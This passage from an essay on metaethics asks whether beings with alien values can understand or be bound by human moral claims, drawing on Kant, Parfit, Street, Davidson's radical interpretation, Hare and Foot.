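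Hutcheson also raised a problem about motive. He remarked that knowing a hundred people's happiness is greater than one person's won't move a man who cares for nobody, just as knowing that "an hundred Stones are greater than one" won't make a man with no desire for heaps start piling them up. Hume turned this into a general argument against rationalism, that moral distinctions can influence what people do but reason alone cannot, so moral distinctions do not come from reason alone. To resist it, a rationalist has to show either that people can recognise a duty without being moved at all or, as Kant tried to show, that reason can move them by itself.

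### Kant's law for all rational beings

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant starts from what he thinks everyone means by a moral law. "Do not lie" applies whatever you want, not just if you want people to trust you or if lying upsets you. If the law rested on a special feature of human beings, such as sympathy, it would apply only to those who had that feature, and a rational being without sympathy would be free to lie. So it must rest on something that nobody subject to it can lack. Only a being that can act on principles can obey or break a law, and Kant calls the ability to act on principles practical reason.

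He thinks this also determines what the law requires. Once we ignore everything a particular being happens to want, we can only ask whether its principle could serve as a law for everyone. Suppose a man wants to borrow money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and he could not borrow by making one. His plan works only if he makes an exception of himself. A being that had never felt guilt or pity could follow this reasoning.

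Another of Kant's examples depends more on what human beings are like. A prosperous man sees others struggling and asks, "What is it to me?" Kant grants that a world in which nobody helped anybody could exist, but says the man can't will it because he will sometimes need help himself. A rational being that never needed anything could apparently will such a world. Kant allows that we need to know about human beings to apply the moral law to them, so he could accept that such a being has different duties. He would still have to explain why it could not disregard the needs of others.

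Kant distinguishes beings like us from a being with a holy will, such as God, which wants nothing contrary to the moral law. The law holds for both, but "ought" doesn't apply to a holy will, because it already does what the law requires. People need to hear "you ought" because they have inclinations that conflict with the law. Two holy wills would therefore have no need to tell each other what they ought to do, though they might understand everything that people say about right and wrong.

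Kant thinks that reason moves the will of finite beings through respect. Respect is a feeling, and in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he describes how it humbles a person's self-conceit. But he holds that reason produces this feeling when someone recognises that a law binds him, whereas sympathy depends on temperament and may be missing. So Kant can agree with Hume that a feeling is involved whenever duty moves a human being, but deny that the feeling makes the duty binding. He admits in the *Groundwork* that nobody can explain how reason alone could produce such a feeling. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he writes that a human being with no susceptibility to moral feeling would be morally dead.

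Even if the rest of the argument works, a sentimentalist can reject its starting point. People may be wrong to talk as though moral laws apply regardless of what anyone wants. Kant acknowledges that analysing the idea of duty doesn't prove that there are any duties. In the last part of the *Groundwork* he tries to prove that there are, starting from the freedom that any being must attribute to itself when it acts. By 1788 he says instead that our awareness of the moral law is a "fact of reason" that needs no such proof. That would satisfy someone who already finds the law in his own thinking, but an agent who reports that it doesn't find it there may want more.

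### Korsgaard on reasons that people can share

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), tries to derive the claims other people have on us from the nature of reasons. She argues against an egoist who accepts that the woman's pain gives her a reason to want the man off her foot, but asks why it should give him one.

Korsgaard models her reply on an argument by Ludwig Wittgenstein. He imagined a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation, which only he can identify. Because whatever seems to him to be S counts as S, he cannot misuse the sign. He therefore cannot use it correctly either, so it means nothing. Korsgaard argues that reasons, like meanings, must be things a person can get wrong. Someone who acts for a reason makes a rule and is then bound by it, which involves two roles even when one person plays both. She concludes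 that if I can hold myself to a reason, another person can hold me to it as well, so reasons are public by nature.

The woman on the train might ask the man standing on her foot, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Korsgaard thinks that if he knows the language, he can't hear this as mere noise. He would think that anyone standing on *his* foot had a reason to move, because he is a person whose pain matters. The woman is also a person, so he has to admit that her pain gives him a reason to move.

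But calling a reason "shareable" can mean either that other people can understand it or that it gives them a reason to act too. Wittgenstein's argument, if it works, shows only that reasons must be shareable in the first sense, and Korsgaard needs the second. A chess player can see that her opponent has an excellent reason to move his bishop, and could explain it to a spectator, without acquiring any reason to help him. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard defends the stronger claim by comparing other people with one's own future self. To carry out any plan, I must treat what I will need tomorrow as a reason for me today, and she thinks people who deal with each other have to treat each other's reasons the same way.

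### A being with reason and none of our feelings

Suppose the passenger standing on the woman's foot is a being that can reason and has plans of its own, but feels no pity, guilt or resentment. If the rationalists are right, it can recognise her claim as moral, because it can distinguish a demand that applies regardless of its desires from advice about how to satisfy them.

Such a being can also understand the claim. It may have to learn by observation that human feet hurt, much as people have had to learn what harms a lobster. Once it knows this, it can judge new cases for itself, whereas the indifferent being in Hume's theory could only report what humans would say. Price went further and asked whether a purely intelligent being would not think it right to secure happiness within its reach. Hutcheson could reply that a being for whom anything counts as happiness already has desires.

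If the being then says it is doing nothing wrong, it contradicts her, because the same law applies to both of them. The being could even be right when every human is wrong. On the rationalist view, human feelings give people no special authority and might make them partial in ways the being is not.

Whether the Martian is answerable to the woman depends on whether reason can move it. Clarke thought that understanding what is fit directs the will of any intelligent being. Kant thought that a being with competing desires must also be capable of respect. He expected every finite rational being to have this capacity because reason itself produces the feeling, so a Martian without sympathy should still have it. If a Martian turned out to lack it, Kant could accept that the Martian understood the woman perfectly and still find it hard to explain how her demand could move it.

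### Agents who make no mistake of their own

The main challenge to rationalism comes from coherent eccentrics, imagined agents who have bizarre values but make no logical or factual mistakes. The philosopher Allan Gibbard describes one in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula knows all the relevant facts, reasons flawlessly and would not change his aim however long he reflected on it.

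Clarke's argument from fairness does not work against Caligula, because he accuses nobody of being unreasonable. If a victim asks how he would like it, Caligula says that he would hate it, and that he would expect his own tormentor to continue for as long as the tormentor enjoyed it. He is Hume's malicious creature with perfect reasoning. If he is possible, a being can reason perfectly and still reject what nearly everyone regards as the plainest moral truth.

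The English philosopher Derek Parfit invented a stranger case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares in the ordinary way about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. He doesn't believe that Tuesday's pain will hurt less or that somebody else will feel it. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

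Parfit thought this man plainly irrational, because a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it. He later used the same kind of intuition in an argument that Edward sets out in numbered steps. Parfit argued that someone who doesn't care about his future agony still has a reason to avoid it. Subjectivists about reasons, who hold that people have reason only to satisfy their present desires, must deny this, so Parfit concluded that subjectivism is false. According to Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, he thought we can grasp such truths just as we grasp that 1 + 1 = 2. Clarke had said something similar about killing the innocent.

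A subjectivist has at least one reply to Parfit's Tuesday example. Agony is partly a matter of hating what one feels, so the man will want his pain to stop when Tuesday comes, and a theory that counts foreseeable future desires can give him a reason now to avoid it. This reply doesn't work for Caligula, because he will have no such desire.

Saying what is wrong with caring about dates is also harder than it looks. Parfit (1984) describes another man, Proximus, who cares more about his nearer future simply because it is nearer, even when he knows the facts and is thinking clearly. Parfit believed that many real people are like this. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, observes that common sense treats some ways of caring about time as rational and others as not, but that these verdicts are surprisingly hard to justify. Indifference to Tuesdays may seem more irrational than impatience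 partly because nobody is actually indifferent to Tuesdays.

### Street's defence of the eccentrics

Sharon Street, an American philosopher, defended such agents in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She is a constructivist who holds that a person's reasons are whatever follows from that person's own values, once those values are consistent and the facts are known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* classifies her view as Humean. Unlike Kantian constructivists, she thinks that no moral conclusions follow from every possible set of values, so a Caligula who coherently valued torture would have reason to torture people.

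She argues that eccentrics seem irrational largely because philosophers describe them in only a sentence or two. Richard Yetter Chappell, in a blog post called *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), reports two ways in which she fills in the Tuesday case. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he might pay £5 to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, although it will hurt more, and on Tuesday pay another £5 to move it back. His Monday and Tuesday selves work against each other, almost as if a new agent took over his body once a week.

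On the second, his attitude never changes, even on Tuesdays. Street imagines a creature called Indy who, perhaps because of an odd evolutionary history, becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might from the heat of burning coals. He feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so it no longer looks irrational for him to plan accordingly.

Chappell replies that Indy is the wrong example. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. He may therefore be responding to a difference in how the pain feels rather than to the day. Chappell then has Indy choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, caused by a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on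 Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses the intense suffering, he looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

This is a good objection to using Indy as a stand-in for Parfit's man. It doesn't refute Street's broader claim, because an Indy who chose Tuesday would still make no mistake by his own standards. Chappell relies on the intuition that such an Indy is irrational anyway, but Street doubts that human intuitions about such an alien creature reveal anything beyond human values.

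Her treatment of Caligula bears more directly on moral communication. A commenter on exapologist's post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013) describes her as separating moral reasons from what someone has reason to do overall. If the two can differ, a victim who tells Caligula that he is acting wrongly may be right, and Caligula may understand and even agree, but he would add, also truthfully, that he has no reason to stop. They could still communicate at the first three levels, but whether he could owe the victim an answer would remain in dispute.

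### What the replies still have to assume

Parfit replies to Street that Caligula is mistaken about reasons, however coherent he may be. Being coherent doesn't make someone right, since a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. But people can usually check a conspiracy theory against the world, whereas no observation will show Caligula that suffering counts against an act.

Street presses this point. As Chappell describes Street's challenge in *Knowing What Matters*, realists accept that moral facts played no part in causing our moral beliefs, and that many incompatible moral outlooks are coherent. It would then be a "striking coincidence" if natural causes had led us to the true one. Parfit answered in *On What Matters* (2011) that under ideal conditions, with full information and no distorting influences, people would come to similar beliefs about what matters. He conceded that if they would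 not, it would be hard to believe that we can recognise such truths at all. So he has to assume that an ideal Caligula is impossible or that some distorting influence is at work in him. He can't identify the distortion merely by pointing to Caligula's love of suffering, because he and Street disagree about whether that love is a mistake.

Kantians claim that Caligula is less coherent than he looks. Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons treats his ends as worth pursuing because he has chosen them, and must therefore value his own capacity to choose. Since Caligula's victims have the same capacity, she concludes that he contradicts himself when he treats theirs as worthless. Caligula could object that suffering is worth causing whether or not anyone chooses it, so his choice isn't what gives it value. Or he may value his own capacity to choose because it is his, as a man may love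 his own children without thinking that he must love everyone's. To rule out this second objection, Korsgaard needs her claim that reasons are public in the stronger sense. The comparison with one's future self doesn't establish that claim, because Parfit's man refuses to treat next Tuesday's pain as a reason for him today.

Even a successful argument of this kind might establish only part of morality. Davis's *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* examines one version, which would require people not to interfere with others' exercise of their rational capacities and to help them possess those capacities. Torturing a senator would clearly break the first requirement. It is less clear whether either requirement would forbid torturing puppies, which the rational Martians see nothing wrong with.

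Street also assumes that some standards apply to everyone, whatever they value. For example, someone who says he is determined to reach Rome but won't take any step towards it has made a mistake, even if he insists that he doesn't care about consistency. She replies that meeting this standard is part of what valuing something *is*, so a person who ignored it entirely would not really value reaching Rome. Korsgaard says the same about respecting the humanity of others. If Street accepts only the standard of consistency, she needs a reason that doesn't already assume that Caligula is coherent.

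## The case that interpreting a mind already requires shared values

Philosophers who argue about Hume's malicious creature or Gibbard's Caligula stipulate what these agents value. Anyone who met one would have to work that out from what it said and did. Some philosophers think we can't find out what another being thinks, about morality or anything else, without assuming that it shares many of our beliefs and some of our values.

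### Wittgenstein's lion

Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose diary example Korsgaard adapted, wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that people who communicate in a language must agree in their judgments as well as in their definitions. He compares this with measuring. Two carpenters might define a metre by the same rod, but if they always got wildly different results measuring the same table, they would hardly share a practice of measuring. Wittgenstein denies that this makes truth a matter of majority opinion, and carpenters whose results generally agree can still be wrong about a particular table. They share a "form of life", roughly the background of activities and reactions that gives measuring its point.

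Similarly, two people might both define "cruel" as "causing suffering for no good reason". If one of them applied it to kicking dogs and the other only to whistling, the definition wouldn't help, because they would presumably differ just as much over "suffering" and "good reason". But Wittgenstein doesn't say how much agreement is enough, and people who disagree about whether boiling lobsters alive is cruel still understand each other.

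The American philosopher Stanley Cavell described what this agreement consists of in *Must We Mean What We Say?* (1969). He thought that no rule guarantees that people will apply a word to new cases in the same way, and that they mostly do so because they share "routes of interest and feeling", a sense of humour, and a sense of what is outrageous or what counts as forgiveness. His view is close to Hume's, but Cavell thought shared feeling supports all of language, not just its moral part.

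Later in the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein remarks that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Some readers connect this with the passage on forms of life and conclude that a lion's words would mean nothing to us because its life is too unlike ours. Others point to the sentences just before the remark, about a traveller who has mastered the language of a country with strange traditions but still doesn't understand its people. On this reading, we could translate what the lion said but would not see why it said it.

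The second reading fits the context better and makes the remark more plausible. Lions eat, sleep, fight and guard their young, so a lion that made the same sound whenever it saw a zebra would give a translator somewhere to start. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett went further, arguing in *Kinds of Minds* (1996) that we could understand a talking lion perfectly well. He thought it would tell us little about ordinary lions, because language would have made its mind so different from theirs.

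On the first reading, a human and a lion could not understand each other's moral claims. On the second, a human might know what the lion had condemned without understanding why, which would make it hard to argue with the lion or to blame it with confidence. Wittgenstein gives no argument for either claim.

### Making sense of a stranger

In *Problems of Rationality*, a posthumous collection, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (2004) bases his argument on a thought experiment he called radical interpretation, in which someone has to understand a speaker of an unknown language without a dictionary or a guide. He adapted it from his teacher W. V. Quine. In Quine's example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, a rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai!"

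The interpreter can see the rabbit and can tell that the speaker accepts "Gavagai!" as true. But she accepts it partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes. She would also accept it if it meant "There's a cat!" and she had mistaken the rabbit for a cat. The interpreter doesn't yet know what she means or what she believes, and can't work out either without knowing the other.

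Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, which tells the interpreter to take the speaker to be largely consistent, largely right and largely like-minded. It has two parts:

- **Coherence.** The interpreter assumes that the speaker mostly reasons consistently. If she accepts a compound sentence exactly when she accepts both of its halves, the word joining them probably means "and".
- **Correspondence.** The interpreter assumes that the speaker mostly believes what the interpreter would believe in her place, especially about things in plain view. If she accepts "Gavagai!" when and only when there is a rabbit about, it probably means that there is a rabbit.

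Both assumptions allow exceptions. An interpreter may decide that the speaker misjudged something in bad light, or may attribute a false belief to her because doing so makes better sense of everything else she says. But Davidson insists that charity is a requirement of interpretation rather than a kindness, because without it the interpreter would have no way to connect the speaker's words with anything.

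Davidson also has to explain why "Gavagai!" is about the rabbit and not, say, the image on the speaker's retina, which also helps to cause the utterance. His answer is triangulation. According to Lillehammer's *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, the interpreter matches the speaker's responses with things in the interpreter's own surroundings. The two respond to each other and to the rabbit, which is the common cause of their responses.

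The method may produce several theories that fit everything a speaker does equally well, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so it does not produce a single correct translation. Davidson didn't find this alarming, because he thought such theories describe the same pattern in different ways, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures.

### From beliefs to wants

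So far, the interpreter has assumed only that the stranger shares her beliefs. In "Expressing Evaluations" (1984), Davidson argues that she must also assume the stranger shares her wants and values. Her evidence is now which sentences the stranger would rather have true. He thinks she can, in principle, work out the stranger's beliefs, wants and meanings together from these preferences. She could even find the stranger's expression for "not both" before understanding any sentence, because it leaves a distinctive pattern in the preferences.

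He illustrates the link between wants and beliefs with a climber who wants to see into the next valley and can climb either of two mountains. K1 is easy but may not give her a view, while K2 is harder but certain to give her one. The best outcome for her is to climb K1 and get the view, the worst is to climb K1 and miss it, and climbing K2 falls in between. If she values climbing K2 exactly halfway between the other two outcomes, she will climb K1 when she thinks it more likely than not to give her a view. So anyone who knows what she wants can tell from her choice what she believes.

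Now suppose the climber is a stranger whose wants are unknown. Every morning, she and the interpreter can both see whether the top of K1 is in cloud. (K2 is always clear.) She climbs K1 on clear mornings and K2 on cloudy ones. The interpreter considers three sets of wants, where *p* is how likely the stranger thinks a view from K1 is:

| Wants assigned | K1 with a view | K2 | K1 without a view | She prefers K1 when |
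|---|---|---|---|---|
| To see the valley without a hard climb | 10 | 5 | 0 | *p* is above ½ |
| To avoid seeing the valley, and to climb hard | 0 | 5 | 10 | *p* is below ½ |
| To count to a million | 5 | 5 | 5 | Never: *p* makes no difference |

With the first set of wants, the stranger is right about the weather every day. With the second, she must believe K1 is in cloud whenever it is clear, and clear whenever it is in cloud. But the interpreter's only reason to think any of her beliefs were about cloud was that they came and went with the cloud. A belief she has only under clear skies is probably not the belief that it is cloudy. If she also says a certain word on clear mornings, the interpreter would, on this reading, have to translate it as "cloudy". With the third set of wants, the interpreter can't tell from her choice of mountain what she expects to see.

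So the interpreter can't assign strange wants and leave the stranger's beliefs as they were. But this doesn't yet show that the stranger must want what the interpreter wants. Someone who really had the second set of wants would climb K2 on clear mornings and K1 on cloudy ones, and an interpreter who assumed she could see the weather would soon guess she was avoiding the view. Hume's malicious creature, which has to notice suffering to enjoy it, would be just as easy to detect.

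Davidson's argument is stronger if we suppose that all the stranger's wants are alien. The interpreter could identify the stranger's dislike of views because so much else about the stranger was ordinary. She carried water because she expected to be thirsty, and she tested each foothold because she didn't want to fall. If she wanted neither to drink nor to stay alive, carrying water would no longer suggest that she believed it quenches thirst, and testing footholds would no longer suggest that she thought they might give way. As the interpreter rules out one ordinary want after another, she loses her grounds for thinking that the stranger has beliefs about water or rock. She then also loses her grounds for translating the stranger's words for these things, and eventually for saying that the stranger wants anything.

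Davidson concludes that an interpreter has to start by supposing that the same things cause similar wants in the interpreter and the person being interpreted. He grants that other evidence often overrides this presumption, and that preferences can perhaps "accommodate larger deviations than belief".

Davidson's account differs from Adam Smith's method of imagining oneself in another person's position. Davidson thinks it makes no sense to ask what I would prefer if I were you, since the answer could be either what I prefer now or what you prefer now. He thinks the interpreter's own values are involved before she imagines anything. She can describe the stranger's wants only in her own sentences, which get their meaning partly from their place among her beliefs and wants.

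### A dilemma for the alien moralist

In "The Objectivity of Values" (1995), Davidson applies this to moral disputes. Before two people can disagree about whether an act was wrong, they must have in mind the same act and the same aspects of it. He thinks that whatever shows their dispute to be genuine will also reveal shared standards that determine who is right. He therefore expects people's "enlightened values", the reasons they would have for valuing things if they had all the other facts right, to converge. If two people seem to differ when neither is ignorant or confused, he concludes that they are talking past each other because one has misinterpreted the other.

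This creates a dilemma for anyone who believes in a wholly alien morality. If we can interpret a being, it shares our basic values, so its morality is not wholly alien, but otherwise we have no grounds for calling any of its states moral judgments. Davidson thinks that a being nobody could interpret even in principle would be "a creature without what we mean by 'thoughts'".

If he is right, Hume had less reason to worry than he told Hutcheson, because anyone who could talk with an angel would already know that it shared some human values.

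Davidson also rejects Wiggins's comparison between values and colours. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether values are in objects or in us, because properties have no location. He holds that judgments about what is green are objective because green things tend to produce the same beliefs in different observers, and any exceptions have an explanation. He says the same about moral values. But his account then depends on whether different observers respond to the same acts in the same way.

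### How much has to be shared

Lillehammer grants Davidson's account of the mind for the sake of argument and asks how much agreement it guarantees. He concludes that only a limited range of basic values must converge, the ones an interpreter needs in order to see someone as acting for reasons at all. The clearest examples are consistency, taking suitable means to one's ends, and considering all the evidence.

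Outside this range, he thinks, well-informed people could use the same moral concepts and still disagree without any of them being mistaken. They might know every fact about a man and agree that whether to compliment him depends on whether it will do him good, but disagree about what is good for him. They might extend a concept to an unfamiliar case in different but reasonable ways. Or they might disagree about what the concept requires. As Lillehammer points out, communists, libertarians and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice.

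Davidson could say that these groups have different concepts of justice. But if one concept requires a tax on inheritance and the other forbids it, groups living under the same government still have to decide whether to collect the tax. Learning that they meant different things by "justice" would not tell them which concept to follow.

In an essay on how people compare one another's interests, Davidson concedes that fairness, justice and social welfare "play no favored role" when we work out what others want. He says this to keep such comparisons free of moral assumptions, but it also means that an interpreter could learn a great deal about a stranger's wants before finding out whether the stranger cared about justice.

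This greatly weakens the first half of the dilemma. Nichols's rational Martians could climb mountains, avoid injury and reason carefully. That would be enough for humans to interpret them, whether or not they minded the torture of puppies. Caligula's victims easily understand him because he wants to stay warm, be obeyed and not be poisoned, and they can recognize his love of suffering as an exception among these ordinary wants.

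Even a human being can lose an evaluative response and remain intelligible. Davidson cites research on people with severe damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. They notice a sudden loud noise but don't react with the usual displeasure. He uses this to illustrate the difference between beliefs and desires, but it also shows that a person can have accurate beliefs about something without having a very common reaction to it.

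Some philosophers have argued that certain wants are unintelligible. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that a man who says he wants a saucer of mud must be able to say what is desirable about having one. Philippa Foot set similar limits on what could count as a moral view. Lillehammer replies that Davidson's account seems to allow for such a want, provided the rest of the man's attitudes are coherent and mostly respond to the world as ours do.

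Lillehammer reports that David Lewis, whose own theory left open how many beings "we" includes, called a view like Davidson's "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true". It seems too good to be true because, if Davidson's argument covered all values, it would establish that every being with a mind belongs among "us", without anyone having to examine those beings. Lewis's remark has less force against the restricted version, which implies agreement only on things like consistency.

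### Two defences

In *Natural Reasons* (1989), the philosopher Susan Hurley defends a version of the view that allows for much moral disagreement. According to Lillehammer, she holds that interpretation requires people to agree about which values bear on a problem, but not about how to solve it when those values conflict. Suppose two sisters disagree about whether to tell their dying father that his business has failed. One puts more weight on honesty and the other on kindness, but each sees that both count. Someone who saw nothing in favour of either value would not be facing the same problem.

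The sisters differ only in degree, like agents A and B, while the outsider differs from them in kind, like C. Hurley's view explains well why human moral disputes can be genuine even when nobody can settle them. It is less clear that every being we can interpret must recognise honesty and kindness as values. To understand the climber, an interpreter would have had to assume that she wanted to avoid a fall, but would not have needed to know whether she ever told lies.

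Myers (2004), in *Finding Value in Davidson*, asks whether Davidson's argument against scepticism about the external world could be adapted to answer scepticism about values. In the original argument, people's beliefs about rabbits can't be mostly false, because those beliefs are responses to rabbits. If the principle of charity works the same way for wants, people's wants can't be mostly mistaken either.

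One apparent difficulty is that people often want incompatible things without anyone being mistaken, as when two mothers each want their own daughter to win a race. Lillehammer refers to Myers for an account of how Davidson can accommodate values that are relative to the person who has them. The mothers want different results, but each is responding in the same way to the fact that a runner is her child.

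A more serious difficulty is that wants may not depend on one another as beliefs do. Davidson argues that nobody can wonder whether she is seeing a black snake without believing many other things, such as that snakes have no feet. A person who wants ice cream also needs some beliefs about ice cream, but it is hard to name any other want she must have. If wants get their content mainly from beliefs, an interpreter who shared a stranger's beliefs could work out what he wanted without wanting any of it herself. Davidson could reply that interpreters learn about beliefs partly from choices, as the case of the two mountains shows, and that choices reveal beliefs only to someone who knows what the chooser wants. That is a good reply for wants like thirst and fear of falling, which guide what people do all day, but it doesn't show that an interpreter has to share a stranger's view of justice.

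### Concepts we could never grasp

According to the second half of the dilemma, a being we can't interpret gives us no ground for calling its states moral. The philosopher Thomas Nagel challenged this reasoning in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They have a language and know a lot about the world, but they can't understand the theory of relativity. The facts that the theory describes would be the same even if everyone were like this. A philosopher among them would be wrong to argue that nothing exists beyond what they can conceive. Nagel thinks that some more advanced beings might understand things we can't, just as we understand things these people can't.

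Davidson's defenders can point out that this is only a partial failure of understanding, since the nine-year-olds could still talk to us about many things. Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017) explains that, on Davidson's view, we would have no reason to credit a speaker with thoughts if we couldn't translate anything the speaker said. Translating some of it, however, would give us common ground that we could use to make sense of local differences.

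But even a partial failure would be a problem for the dilemma. Suppose we could understand what some visitors said about food, weather and geometry, but couldn't translate another large part of their speech. After certain words, a visitor might give up a plan, or the others might refuse to work with it for a month. We would then have some reason to suspect that these words were moral, but no idea what the visitors' morality required. The visitors would share some basic values with us, as Davidson predicts, and still have a morality that we couldn't understand.

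Baldino (2007), in *Incommensurability and Interpretation*, accepts that interpreting a speaker requires charity, but denies that every interpreter has the concepts that charity requires. He admits that he can't observe the same things at a cricket match as someone who understands the game. His remedy is "going native", or learning the other party's concepts from scratch, as a child would, without translating them into one's own.

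An example that Davidson borrows from the travel writer Bruce Chatwin supports Baldino's point. Charles Darwin thought the language of the people he met in Patagonia was a series of grunts. In the 1880s, the missionary Thomas Bridges found that it had a complex structure and an unexpectedly large vocabulary. Darwin's failure to understand these people was no evidence that they had nothing to say. Davidson can answer that he means beings whom nobody could interpret even in principle. But then no number of failed attempts would prove that a particular creature was one of them.

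Going native may also require a newcomer to share more with the community than Baldino allows. Someone new to cricket has human eyesight and probably knows what it is like to want to win. If Cavell is right, people apply words to new cases in the same way because they share interests and feelings. Suppose the visitors' moral words depended on a reaction that no human has. A human who lived among them for years might learn when they used the words and what followed, but still have to ask them about each new case. She would be in the same position as the indifferent being in Hume's argument.

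## The case that a shared use of moral words is enough

The English philosopher R. M. Hare would have said that a human could understand the visitors' moral words even if she never shared the reaction behind them. On his view, what matters most about a moral word is its functional role, or what people use it to do. If she knew that the visitors used a word to commend acts and to settle what to do, she could see what they were recommending and recommend the opposite.

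### The missionary and the cannibals

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare imagines a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book. The book tells him, correctly, which word they use as their most general term of praise. By an odd coincidence, the word is "good". He applies it to people who are meek and gentle. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, quote Hare's account of what happens next. The cannibals know that the missionary is commending these people, and find it odd only that he picks such "unexpected people". They themselves commend those who are "bold and burly" and collect more scalps than average. (Plunkett and Sundell reject the stereotype of native peoples in this story. They retell it because so many philosophers have argued in the same way.)

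Hare argues that "good" means the same to people who apply it by different standards, because its meaning lies mainly in commending. In his example, a missionary says that a man who collects no scalps is good, and cannibals say that he isn't. They plainly disagree. But if the word got its meaning from the standards by which people apply it, the missionary's word would mean, among other things, "doing no murder", the cannibals' word would mean something like "productive of maximum scalps", and both sides could be right.

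Hare's missionary knows from the start that the islanders are praising something, but has to find out what. Hume's traveller Palamedes had the opposite problem in Fourli, where he knew what a word applied to but not whether it was praise. The missionary is better placed to argue, because he knows his hosts approve of what they are describing.

According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, R. M. Hare worried all his life about whether people of different cultures and generations could communicate about morality. His distinction between the meaning of a moral word and the criteria for using it was part of his answer.

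If he is right, the two sides don't need the same moral feelings, but they must both commend things. Whoever wrote the grammar book must have noticed whom the islanders honoured, imitated and held up to their children as examples. Creatures that never imitated anyone or tried to influence each other's choices would not commend anything. Rational Martians without pity could easily meet this condition, since they might praise a careful engineer and hope that others would copy him.

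Commending something is also not enough for moral address. The missionary can praise meekness to the cannibals in the same way he might praise a product, and they can fully understand him without accepting that they owe him an explanation for collecting scalps.

### Clasping the hands

Philippa Foot thought Hare had left out what moral words are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* describes an example from her "Moral Beliefs", in which someone thinks he has a duty to clasp his hands three times in an hour. He does it faithfully and praises others for doing it. If moral judgment were only commending and prescribing, his belief would count as a moral judgment, but Foot denies that it does unless something in the background explains its point. Likewise, she says nobody can be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour unless, say, he is recovering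 from a stroke and finds it very hard to do.

Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, defends this view with the word "rude". To call behaviour rude is to condemn it mildly, so the word has the kind of role that interests Hare. But people can use it correctly only of behaviour that causes offence by showing a lack of respect. If someone says it is rude to walk slowly up to a front door, but doesn't think this offends anyone, Foot says he is misusing the word rather than expressing an unusual opinion about rudeness. He couldn't apologise for his own "rudeness", because he would have to admit that it had caused no offence. He is free to reject etiquette and refuse to discuss it, but if he does discuss it, he can't decide for himself what counts as evidence that something is rude.

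Philippa Foot thinks that harm, benefit and importance limit how moral words can be used. Without these limits, people who insisted that nobody should look at hedgehogs by moonlight might have a basic moral principle "about which nothing more need be said". In *Is Moral a Dirty Word*, Mary Midgley reports a related exchange in which Foot objected that never treading on the lines between paving stones would not be a moral principle, even for someone who always kept to it and expected others to do so. Foot proposed seriousness and a concern with human good and harm as the two marks of the moral.

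Hare (1963) complained that philosophers who tie moral words to a particular content try "to make verbal legislation do the work of moral thought". If "wrong" meant "harmful to human beings", a woman who thought it wrong to destroy an uninhabited forest would contradict herself whenever she said so. She could invent a new word and carry on the argument, and the old definition would not have shown that the forest didn't matter. In his lecture *Descriptivism* (1969), Hare attributed the oddness of valuing something like hand-clasping to what human beings happen to want, not to the meaning of "good". Creatures that cared more about clasping their hands than about eating would not have survived long, so unsurprisingly we find them hard to imagine.

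Foot answered the charge of legislating by arguing that if the hand-claspers' rule isn't a moral rule in the first place, refusing to call it one doesn't exclude a rival morality. She admitted that philosophers might draw the boundary in the wrong place. Nietzsche wrote that he wanted to increase suffering, and she thought any criteria that excluded him as a moralist would be mistaken. But he connected suffering with strength and individuality, which other people can see some point in, and he would not have been a moralist if he had recommended suffering because it puts lines on the face.

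Hare's cannibals easily pass Foot's test, because they can say that bold men protect the village and that scalps show who is bold. So this example doesn't show that commending is enough by itself, since the cannibals and the missionary also share some idea of what counts as a benefit. The hand-claspers are the better test case, and their case suggests that Foot is right about how we recognize something as a morality. A visitor would probably take the clasping for a ritual or a compulsion, and look for some further belief that explained it before calling it their morality.

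Foot's condition concerns subject matter, though, and a being can track harm without being moved by it. The rational Martians know that torture hurts puppies. But Foot also claimed in 1958 that anyone who won't accept such facts as a reason to act or to take up an attitude must give up moral terms altogether, which would exclude the Martians. A Martian might reasonably question this, since it could still tell people which acts were wrong by their own standards, and it would have the right evidence for using the word "wrong".

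### Moral Twin Earth

Hare's argument was a problem for anyone who defined "good" in descriptive terms. By the 1980s, some moral realists thought they could do without a definition, because of a new theory about words like "water".

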